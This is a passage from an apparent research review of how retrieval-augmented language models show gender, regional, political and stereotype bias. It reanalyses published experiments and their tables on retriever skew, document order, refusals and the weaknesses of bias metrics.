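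Part of this change follows from the design. The options are the best-matching man and woman, so if the same embedder ranked them, the single top document is always the biography of one of the two candidates. The prompt tells the model to choose on the basis of that context, so a model that follows the prompt will pick the candidate described, whatever its own preference. Llama chose a man 198 times and a woman 22 times, exactly the split in the retrieved documents. The score of −0.8 therefore reflects the retriever's skew and Llama's compliance with the prompt, and does not show that reading about men gave Llama a general preference for them.

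This design could also explain why the skew shrank with five documents. A longer context is more likely to include the female candidate's biography as well, which gives the model some basis for choosing her.

The instruction probably doesn't fully explain why models follow the documents so closely. Kim and colleagues' gender prompt contained no such instruction, and their models were still highly sensitive. But their document also supplied a ready answer to an open question, so neither experiment shows how much a skewed context would matter if the model had to compare people it already had plenty of information about.

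Refusals also complicate the comparison because they pull the bias score towards zero. Zhao and colleagues counted any output other than a choice of A or B as a refusal, including an empty one. The table converts their published scores and refusal rates back into numbers of answers, and its last column gives the bias score for answered questions only.

| Model | Documents | Man | Woman | No answer | Bias score | Score among answers |
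|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0 | 118 | 102 | 0 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Llama | 1 | 198 | 22 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Llama | 5 | 183 | 37 | 0 | −0.66 | −0.66 |
| Qwen | 0 | 138 | 82 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Qwen | 1 | 197 | 23 | 0 | −0.79 | −0.79 |
| Qwen | 5 | 163 | 57 | 0 | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| Gemma | 0 | 7 | 0 | 213 | −0.03 | −1.00 |
| Gemma | 1 | 168 | 20 | 32 | −0.67 | −0.79 |
| Gemma | 5 | 97 | 5 | 118 | −0.42 | −0.90 |
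| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 220 | 0.00 | none |
| Mistral | 1 | 195 | 23 | 2 | −0.78 | −0.79 |
| Mistral | 5 | 159 | 50 | 11 | −0.50 | −0.52 |

Without documents, Gemma refused 96.8% of the questions and Mistral refused all of them, so their near-zero scores are not evidence of balance. Gemma chose the man in all seven questions it answered, but seven answers are too few to establish a preference, especially as they could come from as few as two occupations.

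With one document, the four models chose men at almost the same rate when they answered. Gemma's overall score of −0.67 was somewhat closer to balance than the others' because it answered less often, not because it resisted the skewed documents better. With five documents, its overall score improved to −0.42 while the skew among its answers grew to −0.90.

Refusals can reverse the apparent effect of retrieval. Of the 200 political questions, Gemma answered only 22 without documents, choosing the liberal option for 21 of them, and 169 with one document. Its score among answered questions went from −0.91 to about −0.20, a shift away from liberal answers, while its overall score went from −0.10 to −0.165, a small shift towards them. Mistral's results show the same reversal. The scores among answered questions are not a clean before-and-after comparison either, because the questions a model answers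 without documents may not be typical.

In the ReFaRAG experiment, adding one political document cut Mistral's refusal rate from 73.5% to 0.5% and Gemma's from 85.5% to 8%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models may have treated the document as a sign of the user's opinion and matched their answers to it, or that the document may have weakened the training that makes them avoid sensitive questions. The prompt could also explain the drop. If the runs without retrieval used the same prompt with the context left blank, it was reasonable for the models to refuse, because they were told to answer from a context that was empty.

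A model's own bias also depends heavily on how the question is asked. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.52 in Kim and colleagues' test, where it could name anyone, and −0.07 here, where it had to choose between one man and one woman. Offering one candidate from each group removes most of the ways a model can leave out women, because it no longer has to produce a woman's name itself. The two tests also asked different questions, but the gap is still a reason not to treat a model's own bias as fixed.

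### Newer and larger models

These controlled gender experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Tests on models from 2025 measure how answers follow documents in general, or how models handle political articles, but not how answers follow the gender mix of the documents.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) is the closest match to this question. It uses 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, each with about nine web passages, some supporting yes and some no. The four models tested included Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-R1-8B and a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 family. Their answers agreed with the majority of the passages 68% to 73% of the time. That range overstates the passages' influence, since a model may already have held the majority view. Adding the full set of passages changed the models' answers on only 10% to 22%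 of the questions.

The passages had much more influence when all of them opposed the model's initial answer. Distinct passages then changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, and reworded copies of a single passage did so in 70% to 77%. Repetition seems to have influenced the model at least as much as independent support. If the same holds for groups, many near-identical pages about one person could skew the answers more than the range of people in the collection would suggest. The linear equation cannot capture this because it treats every document in a given position as equally influential.

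Order still had a small effect. With one passage on each side, Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the supporting passage came first. Naphade also asked that model which passage had influenced it most, then removed each passage in turn to check. The model named the right one for only 26% of 200 questions. Because the model's answers about influence are unreliable, position weights have to come from experiments like those of Zhao and colleagues.

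A single document can also change the answers of more capable models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku on health questions. The models answered correctly more often with one helpful document than with none, and least often with misleading documents of a type labelled "Liar". A strong model might keep to the correct answer on a health question despite a misleading document, but it has no single correct answer to keep to when naming a man or a woman would be equally valid.

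Studies disagree on whether larger models follow documents more or less closely. Naphade found that larger models shifted less. The fitted trend across ten Llama and Qwen models implies that a model with 70 billion parameters shifts about a third less than one with 1 billion, though size explained under half of the variation. Kim and colleagues found the opposite for Llama on politics, where the largest model was the most sensitive. They suggest that bigger models are better at following instructions, including an instruction to use the context. Both findings could hold if a larger model relies more on its training for facts but complies when a prompt tells it to choose from the text, though no one has tested this directly.

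Lai and colleagues found some evidence that larger models take up more from political sources. They put their left, centre and right articles in the prompt and measured what share of the slanted facts found in only one article reappeared in the answer. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, that share was 6 to 13 percentage points higher at 72 billion parameters than at 7 billion, depending on the political side, and within Llama 3.1 it was 3 to 8 points higher at 70 billion than at 8 billion.

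Because the input was always balanced, the experiment shows what slant a model introduces, but not how sensitive its answers are to changes in the input's balance. Newer models were no more balanced than older ones. Qwen3-32B, from 2025, reproduced 64% of the slanted facts from the right and 51% of those from the left. Seven of the eight models reproduced more from the right than from the left, although many of the gaps were within the margin of error.

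That is the reverse of the liberal lean in the multiple-choice tests. The right-wing article's position could have contributed if the prompt always listed it last. Choosing between two political statements and selecting facts for a summary may also be different behaviours. In that case, a model's political own-bias score from a multiple-choice test would not predict which side gains when the model writes a full answer from balanced documents.

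## What does a model do when both groups offer a right answer, or neither does?

In Zhao and colleagues' gender questions, the model had to choose between a man and a woman. Wu and colleagues also put one candidate from each group in every question, but they let the model answer "Both", "Neither" or "Insufficient information to decide". Their test therefore also covers cases where a balanced answer is available and cases where naming anyone is a mistake.

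### The test questions

The questions come from the 2022 Fair Ranking Track of TREC, a yearly series of shared tests for search systems. The track's purpose is to help Wikipedia editors find articles that need work, while giving articles about different groups a fair chance of being seen (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023, *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track*). Each topic belongs to a WikiProject, a team of editors who look after one subject. An article counts as relevant if that team has tagged it. Labels for gender and region come mostly from Wikidata. Men outnumber women among the labelled biographies by more than four to one (1,495,445 to 353,301).

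Wu and colleagues turned 48 of these topics into multiple-choice questions. For each of four scenarios, they drew 100 pairs of candidates per topic, one from the protected group and one from the other group, which gave 4,800 questions per scenario. They took the irrelevant candidates from the lists for other topics.

| Relevant candidates | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Both | Either name, or "Both" |
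| Neither | "Neither" |
| Only the woman or non-European | That candidate |
| Only the man or European | That candidate |

In the main setup, the embedder E5-base retrieved five documents and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 generated the answer. Wu and colleagues compared this setup with the same model without retrieval and with four more complex systems. Selective-Context compresses the retrieved text. SKR first checks whether a question needs retrieval. FLARE retrieves only when the model's confidence drops during generation, and Iter-RetGen alternates several times between retrieval and generation.

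### Group disparity and equalized odds

When both candidates are relevant, Wu and colleagues look only at the right answers. If W of them name just the woman, M name just the man and B are "Both", then:

group disparity = (W − M) / (W + M + B)

This is the bias score restricted to right answers, with "Both" counted as neutral. A positive value means the answers favour women, or non-Europeans in the geography test.

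When neither candidate is relevant, naming either of them is wrong, and the measure covers only the wrong answers that name one person:

group disparity = (W − M) / (W + M)

The two versions are hard to compare because the second leaves out B. If a model answers "Both" most of the time, a few picks that mostly favour one group barely change the first score but can push the second close to 1 or −1.

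For the scenarios with one relevant candidate, they adapt equalized odds, a standard from machine learning under which a system should be right and wrong at the same rates for every group. They compute two gaps:

right-pick gap = share naming the woman when only she is relevant − share naming the man when only he is relevant

wrong-pick gap = share naming the woman when only the man is relevant − share naming the man when only the woman is relevant

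Positive values again lean towards the protected group, although a positive wrong-pick gap means that the model names women in error more often.

### What plain retrieval changed

| | Gender, no documents | Gender, retrieval | Geography, no documents | Geography, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both relevant: accuracy | 0.876 | 0.905 | 0.877 | 0.890 |
| Both relevant: group disparity | −0.015 | −0.022 | 0.119 | −0.029 |
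| Neither relevant: accuracy | 0.519 | 0.216 | 0.549 | 0.240 |
| Neither relevant: group disparity | 0.065 | 0.169 | 0.008 | −0.048 |
| Only protected candidate relevant: accuracy | 0.485 | 0.442 | 0.487 | 0.382 |
| Only other candidate relevant: accuracy | 0.479 | 0.480 | 0.366 | 0.461 |
| Right-pick gap | 0.006 | −0.038 | 0.121 | −0.079 |

When both candidates were relevant, retrieval made almost no difference to the gender balance. The disparity score stayed between −0.022 and 0.024 across all six systems. Wu and colleagues give no error bars, but if the questions were independent, each score would have a standard error of about 0.01, so a move from −0.015 to −0.022 could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each topic supplies 100 questions that may give similar results.

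The geography score moved much further, from a clear lean towards non-Europeans to a slight lean towards Europeans. Without documents, 12% of the right answers named only the European and 24% only the non-European. With retrieval, the figures were 23% and 20%. These shares became more even, but "Both" fell from 64% to 56% of right answers, so the model left out one of two relevant candidates more often.

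It is also unclear who counts as protected in the geography test. The track sorts articles into about twenty world regions, including Northern America, and Wu and colleagues reduce these to European and non-European. Taken literally, this split puts Americans in the protected group along with Nigerians. The model's initial lean towards non-Europeans could be partly a lean towards Americans.

The largest effect came when neither candidate was relevant. Accuracy on the gender questions fell from 0.519 to 0.216, and on geography it fell slightly further. Results from the other systems suggest that the retrieved biographies were responsible. Iter-RetGen, which retrieves repeatedly, had the lowest accuracy on the gender questions, at 0.171. SKR, which sometimes skips retrieval, reached 0.354, and FLARE, which seldom found the candidates' biographies, reached 0.657. A model may be more likely to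 call someone relevant when it has just been given their biography.

Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. Ekstrand and colleagues warn that almost all WikiProjects have incomplete tagging, so an untagged article may still be relevant. Retrieval could expose such cases by giving the model a biography that mentions the topic. But the labels would have to be wrong for a large share of the pairs to explain a drop of 30 percentage points.

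The tilt towards women among these wrong answers rose from 0.065 to 0.169, as women's share of the single names went from 53% to 58%. That rise is weaker evidence than the fall in accuracy, because Wu and colleagues do not report how many answers named one person, and there may have been few. When exactly one candidate was relevant, plain retrieval led the model to name the wrong one alone in under 2% of cases. If 300 answers in each run named a single irrelevant person, the rise would be only about 1.3 standard errors. The evidence for the tilt itself looks stronger, since all six systems tilted towards women here, by 0.034 to 0.225. The tilt also can't come from a preference for the first option, because the template always lists the man first.

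When only one candidate was relevant, retrieval affected the two groups differently. On geography, the model became 9 percentage points better at picking out a relevant European and 10 points worse at picking out a relevant non-European. On gender, it became 4 points worse at picking out a relevant woman and did not change for men. These gaps are several times the standard error. The wrong-pick gap on gender shrank from 0.012 to 0.001.

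Accuracy stayed below 50% for both groups throughout these two scenarios. One reason may be that the 100-word extracts may not mention the subject editors tagged the article for.

Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy and fairness trade off against each other, because the most accurate system was not the most balanced in any of the eight combinations of scenario and dataset. This is weak evidence, since even if accuracy and balance were unrelated, there would be about a one-in-four chance that the most accurate of six systems was never the most balanced across the eight combinations.

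### Which part of the system causes the tilt?

Wu and colleagues then swapped parts of the system and tested each version on the gender questions with two relevant candidates. Of the retrievers, E5-base came closest to balance. BM25, which matches words, tilted the answers further towards women than E5-base did, while E5-large, a bigger version of E5-base, tilted them towards men in every system. The researchers conclude that the retriever matters more than any other part for both accuracy and balance.

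To explain the difference between the embedders, they measured how high each candidate's own biography appeared among the five results. They used mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on, with 0 if the biography is missing. With Selective-Context, E5-base scored 0.54 for women's biographies and 0.43 for men's. E5-large was much worse at finding either, scoring 0.20 for women's and 0.24 for men's.

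E5-base favoured women, whereas GTE-base ranked a man first for nine in ten questions with the occupation collection. The tasks differ, though, because here the question contains both candidates' names. If the retriever searches with the whole question, it can match those names, and the number of other men in the collection matters less.

Later results make the explanation by rank less convincing. Park and colleagues compared how often their system's retrieval stage delivered each candidate's article with which candidate the answers favoured. The gender whose articles reached the model more often was also the favoured one in five of nine topics on questions built from the TREC data, and in four of nine on RoMQA, a dataset of questions with many right answers. Both results are about what would be expected by chance.

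Retrieving more documents reduced plain retrieval's tilt towards women, which was strong with one document. The score was 0.042 with two documents and −0.022 with five. A single document can describe only one candidate, and E5-base tended to rank the woman's biography higher. As in Zhao and colleagues' test, a longer context is more likely to include both biographies, so adding documents changes which candidates are covered as well as the amount of text. FLARE's score hardly changed, and its accuracy did not improve.

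Compressing the text or letting the system decide when to retrieve had little effect overall. When the systems did retrieve, FLARE's answers leaned further towards men than SKR's, but the two systems retrieved for different sets of questions.

The choice of generator affected balance more than accuracy. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters leaned towards men across the systems, while the direction of the 8-billion version's lean depended on the system. Wu and colleagues suggest that the larger model may improve fairness, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent lean. Park and colleagues compared the same two models on RoMQA and found that the average size of the gender gap within a topic was 0.030 for the larger model and 0.017 for the smaller one. The larger model's widest gap was in computer science, where it favoured women, so its lean towards men is not universal. Both models date from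 2024, and a comparison of two sizes from one family is weak evidence about newer models.

### One document each, in a different order

In the most informative of these experiments, Wu and colleagues removed the retriever. They gave the model exactly two documents, the correct biography for each candidate, and changed only their order.

| Documents in the context | Accuracy, plain | Group disparity, plain | Accuracy, compressed | Group disparity, compressed |
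|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two retrieved by E5-base | 0.879 | 0.042 | 0.858 | 0.038 |
| Man's biography first | 0.964 | −0.133 | 0.954 | −0.188 |
| Woman's biography first | 0.968 | −0.009 | 0.954 | 0.000 |

The documents were balanced in number both times, with a bias score of zero. Yet with the man's biography first, answers naming only the man outnumbered answers naming only the woman by about 610 among about 4,600 right answers. With the woman's first, the difference was about 40, and accuracy hardly changed. Even if every right answer had named only one person, the gap of 0.124 between the two disparities would be about six standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

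An equal number of documents therefore does not guarantee equal treatment. If order were the only influence, the two scores would be equal in size and opposite in sign, such as −0.06 and 0.06. But their midpoint is −0.071, so something else pushed the answers towards men whichever biography came first. The first and second position weights differ by about 0.06, but the experiment cannot show their sum.

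The remaining push could be a preference for men, but without documents the same model scored only −0.015. It could also come from the list of options, where the template always puts the man's name before the woman's, so a model that favours the first name listed would appear to favour men. Randomising the order of the names would separate these explanations. Until then, the near-zero score with the woman's biography first is best read as two leans that happened to cancel. Wu and colleagues propose reordering the documents as a correction, but putting women's first could create a skew in a system that doesn't already lean towards men.

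The experiment isolates order because it keeps the number of documents fixed. Wu and colleagues did not run a matching test that varied the ratio, for example two biographies of women to one of a man, while controlling for position, so their agriculture example only illustrates that effect. The order experiment also weakens the case for a trade-off, because supplying the right biographies with the woman's first raised accuracy by 9 percentage points and brought the disparity closer to zero.

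### Stereotype questions and negative wording

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues used 1,104 questions about rich and poor people from BBQ, a hand-written test of whether models rely on stereotypes. Half of the questions don't give enough information to choose a group. For example, one describes a neighbourhood with a rich part and a poor part and asks which group uses drugs, and the right answer is that nobody can tell.

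On these unsettled questions, plain retrieval lowered accuracy from 80% to 62%, raising the number of wrong answers from 112 to 209. Among answers that named a group, the share naming the poor rose only from 76% to 80%, which could be chance. Retrieval mainly made the model answer when it should have declined, as it did when neither candidate was relevant. Wu and colleagues describe the result as a bias towards the protected group, but naming a group in answer to the drugs question accuses that group.

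On the other half of the questions, where the text does settle the answer, accuracy fell from 88% to 70%. When the rich group was the right answer, the model wrongly named the poor in 8.1% of cases, up from 2.5%. The reverse error stayed at 2.2%. The encyclopedia extracts could do little except distract the model, because these questions already contained everything it needed.

The appendix also reverses the main test by asking which answer is *irrelevant* to the topic. With two relevant candidates, accuracy fell and the answers leaned further towards women. With two irrelevant candidates, the lean changed inconsistently. Negative wording may confuse models, but the published template also contains a simpler source of confusion, because it asks for the irrelevant answer and then tells the model to "select the relevant answer". The reversal also changes the right response to two relevant candidates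 from naming them to "Neither", so the lean under each wording describes a different kind of answer.

### Other tests on the same data

Park and colleagues reused the question template for nine of the topics, with the same embedder and the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They randomised the order of the names, added a reranker, gave the retriever a shorter query containing both names, and counted any reply that named both candidates as "Both". The model answered "Both" 89.9% of the time, named only the man 3.8% of the time and named only the woman 2.6%, so a slight lean towards men remained even with the names in random order. In Wu and colleagues' test, the shares of all answers were about 49%, 22% and 20%. Too many details changed between the tests to tell which mattered, but how often the model names only one candidate clearly depends on the setup.

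They also checked whether the direction of the tilt was stable. In both the TREC data and RoMQA, they measured each topic's tilt on two sets of questions with no candidates in common. They kept a topic only if the direction was the same in both sets of each dataset. Nine of 16 topics passed. About four would pass by chance, so some topics have a real tilt, but a single measurement for one topic can easily give the wrong direction.

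Dehghan and McDonald used the track's articles for a different task, in which the model wrote an article from its title or a title from its article. Retrieval generally improved the results but widened the accuracy gaps between groups of questions, such as those about popular and unpopular subjects.

The format of the question probably matters more than any of these adjustments. In Tikoo's open-question test, which used biographies from the same track, women made up 13.4% of the sources that GPT-4o mini cited under standard ranking, close to their 12.5% share of the exposure in the retrieved documents. This test is only loosely comparable with Wu and colleagues' work, because it used a different embedder and generator and its prompt allowed only people who appeared in the context. But the multiple-choice format always supplies a woman's name, so a near-zero disparity there is weak evidence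 of how often the same system would name women unprompted.

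## Does retrieval make stereotyped answers more or less likely?

A system that names women and men equally often can still treat them unfairly. It might answer, without evidence, that the secretary in a story is the woman, or that the reckless driver is the old man. Retrieved documents could make such answers more likely by repeating stereotypes, or less likely by providing better evidence.

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree on whether retrieval makes stereotyped answers more likely. Two found that it mostly increased bias, one found that it increased bias in small models but reduced it in some larger ones, and one found that it usually reduced bias. The document collections they used ranged from sentences that state stereotypes outright to ordinary Wikipedia text, and only some of their tests allowed a model to decline to answer.

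### The BBQ test

Two of the studies use BBQ, the hand-written test from which Wu and colleagues took their questions about rich and poor people. Each item has a short scene with two people, a question, and three answers: one person, the other person, or "unknown". In one scene, a board meeting starts late because a man and a woman have not arrived, and the question is who the secretary was. The scene does not give enough information to tell, so "unknown" is the right answer. A second version adds that the woman was running the meeting and the man was taking the notes, which makes the man the right answer.

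The unsettled version tests whether a model uses a stereotype to supply the missing answer. The settled version is there because a model could otherwise look perfectly fair by answering "unknown" to everything. It also tests whether the model follows evidence that contradicts a stereotype.

A common score for the unsettled questions is:

stereotype score = 100 × (S − C) / N

Here S is the number of answers that fit the stereotype, C is the number that go against it, and N is the number of questions. This is the bias score multiplied by 100, with "fits the stereotype" in place of "favours women", and it has the same weakness, which is that opposite errors cancel out. A model that gives two stereotyped answers and one opposite answer to 100 unsettled questions scores 1. A model that gives 40 stereotyped answers and 39 opposite ones also scores 1, although it is wrong 79 times instead of three.

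For the settled questions, the score is the model's accuracy when the scene fits the stereotype minus its accuracy when the scene contradicts it. Retrieved documents had less influence on the answers to these questions, so the scores below are for unsettled questions unless otherwise stated.

### When the documents state stereotypes

*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* provides the best-controlled comparison of collections. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala gathered 64,142 sentences about gender, age, race and religion from nine existing datasets and treated each sentence as a document. They paired each stereotype with a reversed version, so a claim that women cannot drive was matched with a claim that men cannot. They compared three collections: stereotypes only, reversed stereotypes only, and both together. The retriever supplied ten sentences per question, which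 the prompt labelled "social impressions". The prompt also included a warning that the sentences might contain stereotypes and an instruction to focus on the question.

Despite the warning, the stereotyped collection raised the gender score of all 16 models, by an average of 8.4 points. For ten of them, the 95% confidence intervals with and without retrieval did not overlap. The reversed collection lowered the score of 13 models, and the average change was −5.2 points. With the mixed collection, the scores of eight models rose and those of the other eight fell, and the average change was −0.2 points. The models and questions were the same each time, so the average change depended on which sentences the retriever could find.

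The researchers also varied the share of stereotyped sentences in the collection. For the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 7B, the score was 24.0 when every sentence was a stereotype, 15.4 when half were, and 10.2 when none were. Moving from all stereotypes to none changed the collection's bias score by 2 and the answers' score by about 0.14 on the same scale, a sensitivity of about 0.07. The sensitivity of the 14-billion-parameter version was almost the same. Both are far below the values near 1 estimated for some models in Kim and colleagues' naming test, perhaps because a sentence about women drivers, unlike a biography, contains no answer to copy. It may also matter that BBQ lets the model decline to answer and that this prompt told it to be wary of the documents.

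In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) also varied the share of biased text from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 points. In one task, models predicted whether US students had high or low reading scores in PISA, an international school test. The collection held records of other students, and in the biased records every girl had a high score and every boy a low one. Without retrieval, the share of girls that Qwen3-8B predicted to score high differed from the share of boys by 0.06. This gap was 0.12 with the original records and grew at every step, to 0.45 when all the records were biased.

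The first part of that rise is hard to interpret because the researchers counted the original records as "clean". If girls scored higher in those records, a model could produce a gap by predicting accurately. The growth from 0.12 to 0.45 is better evidence because the researchers created that difference themselves.

The results on BBQ were less regular. The table shows average scores on a scale from −100 to 100, where higher scores mean more stereotyped answers.

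| Model | No documents | Clean collection | 20% biased | 80% biased | All biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.6 | 12.3 | 16.2 | 23.4 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6.8 | 14.9 | 12.4 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that a collection with only 20% biased text is enough to produce biased answers. The results for Qwen3-14B fit this well, since clean documents barely affected its answers but a small share of biased ones did. For Qwen3-8B, switching from no documents to a clean collection produced most of the change seen with a fully biased one. Llama 3.2 3B scored worst with the clean collection.

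### Other groups, languages and retrievers

Stereotypes about one kind of group can affect answers about another. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala asked BBQ questions about nationality, disability, physical appearance and sexual orientation, none of which their collection was meant to cover. For the nationality questions, 68% of the retrieved sentences were about race. GPT-3.5's score on these questions rose from 17.8 to 24.1, and Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 11.8 to 17.0. But the two models' scores hardly changed on sexual orientation, although 89% of the sentences retrieved for those questions were gender stereotypes.

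In a related test, Hu and colleagues combined biased documents about one kind of group with clean documents about another. Some pairings made answers more stereotyped and others made them less stereotyped. The researchers suggest that developers have trained models more carefully on prominent categories such as race, leaving categories such as religion and age more exposed. The individual pairings are weak evidence for this. Qwen3-8B's religion scores, for example, moved only in steps of about 11 points, which suggests they depend on very few answers.

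The effect of a stereotyped collection also appeared in Chinese and Japanese. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala machine-translated their sentences and used versions of BBQ written for those languages. Averaged over five models, the gender score rose from 9.0 to 31.8 in Chinese and from 1.5 to 11.2 in Japanese. The translation may partly explain the difference between the languages. Native speakers checked 100 translated sentences in each language and found that 16% of the Japanese sentences had lost a gender pronoun, compared with 2% of the Chinese ones. A sentence without the pronoun may be harder to retrieve and may no longer express the stereotype.

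Changing the retriever had a less predictable effect. With the mixed collection, BM25 returned fewer stereotypes than the two embedders did (46% of its results, against 49% and 59%), yet it produced the highest gender score for four of five models. Only GPT-3.5's rise with BM25, from 5.2 to 17.4, was clearly beyond the margin of error. The share of stereotyped sentences in the context is therefore a poor predictor of which retriever will produce the highest gender score. BM25 may find sentences that share more words with the scene, which could give each sentence more influence, but the researchers did not test this.

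### Why clean documents can still do harm

Hu and colleagues ran 1,046 BBQ questions through GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With a completely clean collection, stereotyped answers rose from 220 to 330 for GPT-4o and from 224 to 354 for GPT-4o mini. With a completely biased collection, GPT-4o gave 360 and GPT-4o mini gave 340, so GPT-4o mini gave slightly more stereotyped answers with clean documents than with biased ones. If the counts include questions that the facts of the scene settle, some of these answers may be correct, because those facts sometimes fit the stereotype.

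Their explanation is that retrieved text makes a model more confident. The model then chooses a person when it would otherwise have answered "unknown", and some of those choices follow a stereotype. This can happen even if the documents contain no prejudice.

The design of the clean collection suggests a simpler explanation. Each clean document consisted of a BBQ scene with enough detail to settle a question, the question itself and the correct answer. In every published example, that answer is a person, never "unknown". A model that reads five such examples may follow the pattern and always pick someone. In one test, the model had to say whether an elderly mother or a child was reckless, without being told what either had done. The retriever found near-copies of the scene in which one relative had been caught drinking and driving, and the model changed its answer from "not known" to the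 elderly mother.

Some evidence suggests that worked examples have this kind of influence. When Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala added four examples to the prompt without retrieval, including some with the answer "not enough information", average accuracy on unsettled questions rose from 72% to 81% across four models.

But worked examples cannot be the whole explanation. The sentences in Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala's collections contained no questions or answers, yet all three collections made "unknown" answers on gender rarer for 14 of the 16 models. Wikipedia extracts had a similar effect on answers to Wu and colleagues' questions about rich and poor people. So three very different kinds of text made models more likely to name someone. This supports the first half of Hu and colleagues' account, although none of the studies measured confidence directly or added unrelated text of the same length for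 comparison.

Fewer "unknown" answers also make the stereotype score misleading. The next table shows how often each kind of answer occurred on the unsettled gender questions, calculated from Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala's scores and accuracy figures. The calculation assumes that every answer other than "unknown" named one of the two people.

| Model | Collection | Stereotyped | Opposite | Unknown | Score |
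|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 30.0% | 24.8% | 45.2% | 5.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Stereotypes | 43.4% | 28.8% | 27.8% | 14.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Mixed | 41.9% | 30.6% | 27.6% | 11.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Reversed | 41.2% | 36.7% | 22.1% | 4.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 14.3% | 4.3% | 81.5% | 10.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Stereotypes | 30.7% | 6.7% | 62.6% | 24.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Mixed | 26.2% | 10.8% | 63.0% | 15.4 |
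| Qwen 2.5 7B | Reversed | 26.0% | 15.9% | 58.1% | 10.2 |
| o4-mini | None | 3.1% | 1.0% | 95.9% | 2.1 |
| o4-mini | Stereotypes | 11.6% | 1.9% | 86.5% | 9.7 |
| o4-mini | Mixed | 10.6% | 3.4% | 86.0% | 7.2 |
| o4-mini | Reversed | 12.3% | 7.4% | 80.3% | 4.8 |

GPT-3.5's score was slightly better with the reversed collection than without retrieval, but its stereotyped answers rose from 30% to 41%. The score didn't reflect this increase because answers against the stereotype rose by about as much. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained to reason before answering, gave at least as many stereotyped answers with the reversed collection as with the stereotyped one. Adding opposing stereotypes to a collection can therefore balance the score while making unsupported claims about both groups more common.

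With the mixed collection and BM25, GPT-3.5 gave stereotyped answers to about 39% of the questions, compared with 42% in the table, where the retriever was an OpenAI embedder. Its score was higher with BM25 only because it gave far fewer answers that went against the stereotype.

### When the documents are ordinary text

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, used Wikipedia and web pages rather than a collection of stereotypes, which few organisations would build. The model reads 1,000 stereotyped sentences from CrowS-Pairs, a dataset covering nine types of bias, and answers "yes" or "no" to whether it agrees with each one. One example is a claim that Black people never tell the truth. The unfairness score is the share of sentences the model agrees with. The table gives the results with three Wikipedia passages retrieved by either BM25 or an embedder called Contriever.

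| Model | No documents | BM25 | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.023 | 0.167 | 0.431 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.320 | 0.356 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.059 | 0.154 | 0.163 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.059 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.298 | 0.210 | 0.231 |
| GLM-4-Flash | 0.132 | 0.019 | 0.049 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The two small Llama models became much more likely to agree with stereotypes. Mistral's change from 0.335 to 0.356 could easily be chance, as could the slight improvement in Llama 3 70B. Only GPT-4o mini and GLM-4-Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, clearly improved. The small Llama models did even worse with web pages than with Wikipedia, reaching 0.571 and 0.250 when Contriever was the retriever.

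Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of retriever matters little. That is true for most of the models, but the 1B Llama agreed with more than twice as many stereotypes with Contriever as with BM25.

One of their examples shows how a document with no prejudiced content can lead to a stereotyped answer by making the stereotype seem better supported. The test sentence describes Betty, who is "obviously black", enjoying soul food at a family cookout. The retriever found a passage on the origins of soul food in the cooking of enslaved people. The model's output then agreed with the sentence, on the grounds that the food's cultural importance made it reasonable to assume that Betty was Black.

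However, every sentence in the test is a stereotype, so anything that makes a model answer "yes" more often counts as greater unfairness. The 1B Llama agreed with 2% of the sentences when given no documents and 43% when given them. It may have become more prejudiced, or the longer prompt may have disrupted a tendency to answer "no". Asking the same models about neutral sentences and reversed stereotypes would help distinguish these explanations.

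Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, reached a more favourable conclusion about ordinary text. For each question, they gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B five passages of about 250 words each, taken from either Wikipedia or a sample of a large web crawl. Their datasets covered more than 13 types of bias.

In their main test, the model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two words. For example, a chess player may be "Asian", which fits a stereotype, or "Hispanic", which does not. If P(s) is the probability the model gives the stereotyped word and P(a) is the probability it gives the other, the score for that sentence is:

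max(0, log P(s) − log P(a))

On this test, the claim that retrieval reduces bias holds for Llama but not for Mistral. Llama's average score fell from 2.72 without documents to 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with the web crawl. It fell for nine of the ten types of bias and rose for socioeconomic status. Mistral's average score rose slightly, from 1.41 without documents to 1.47 with Wikipedia and 1.56 with the web crawl, and seven of the ten types of bias got worse with both collections.

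The formula can also show a reduction when the model's choices have not changed. Suppose a model favours the stereotyped word by 4 in one sentence and the non-stereotyped word by 4 in another. The formula counts the second sentence as 0, so the average is 2. If a retrieved passage makes the model less certain and halves both preferences, the average falls to 1, although the model still picks the same two words.

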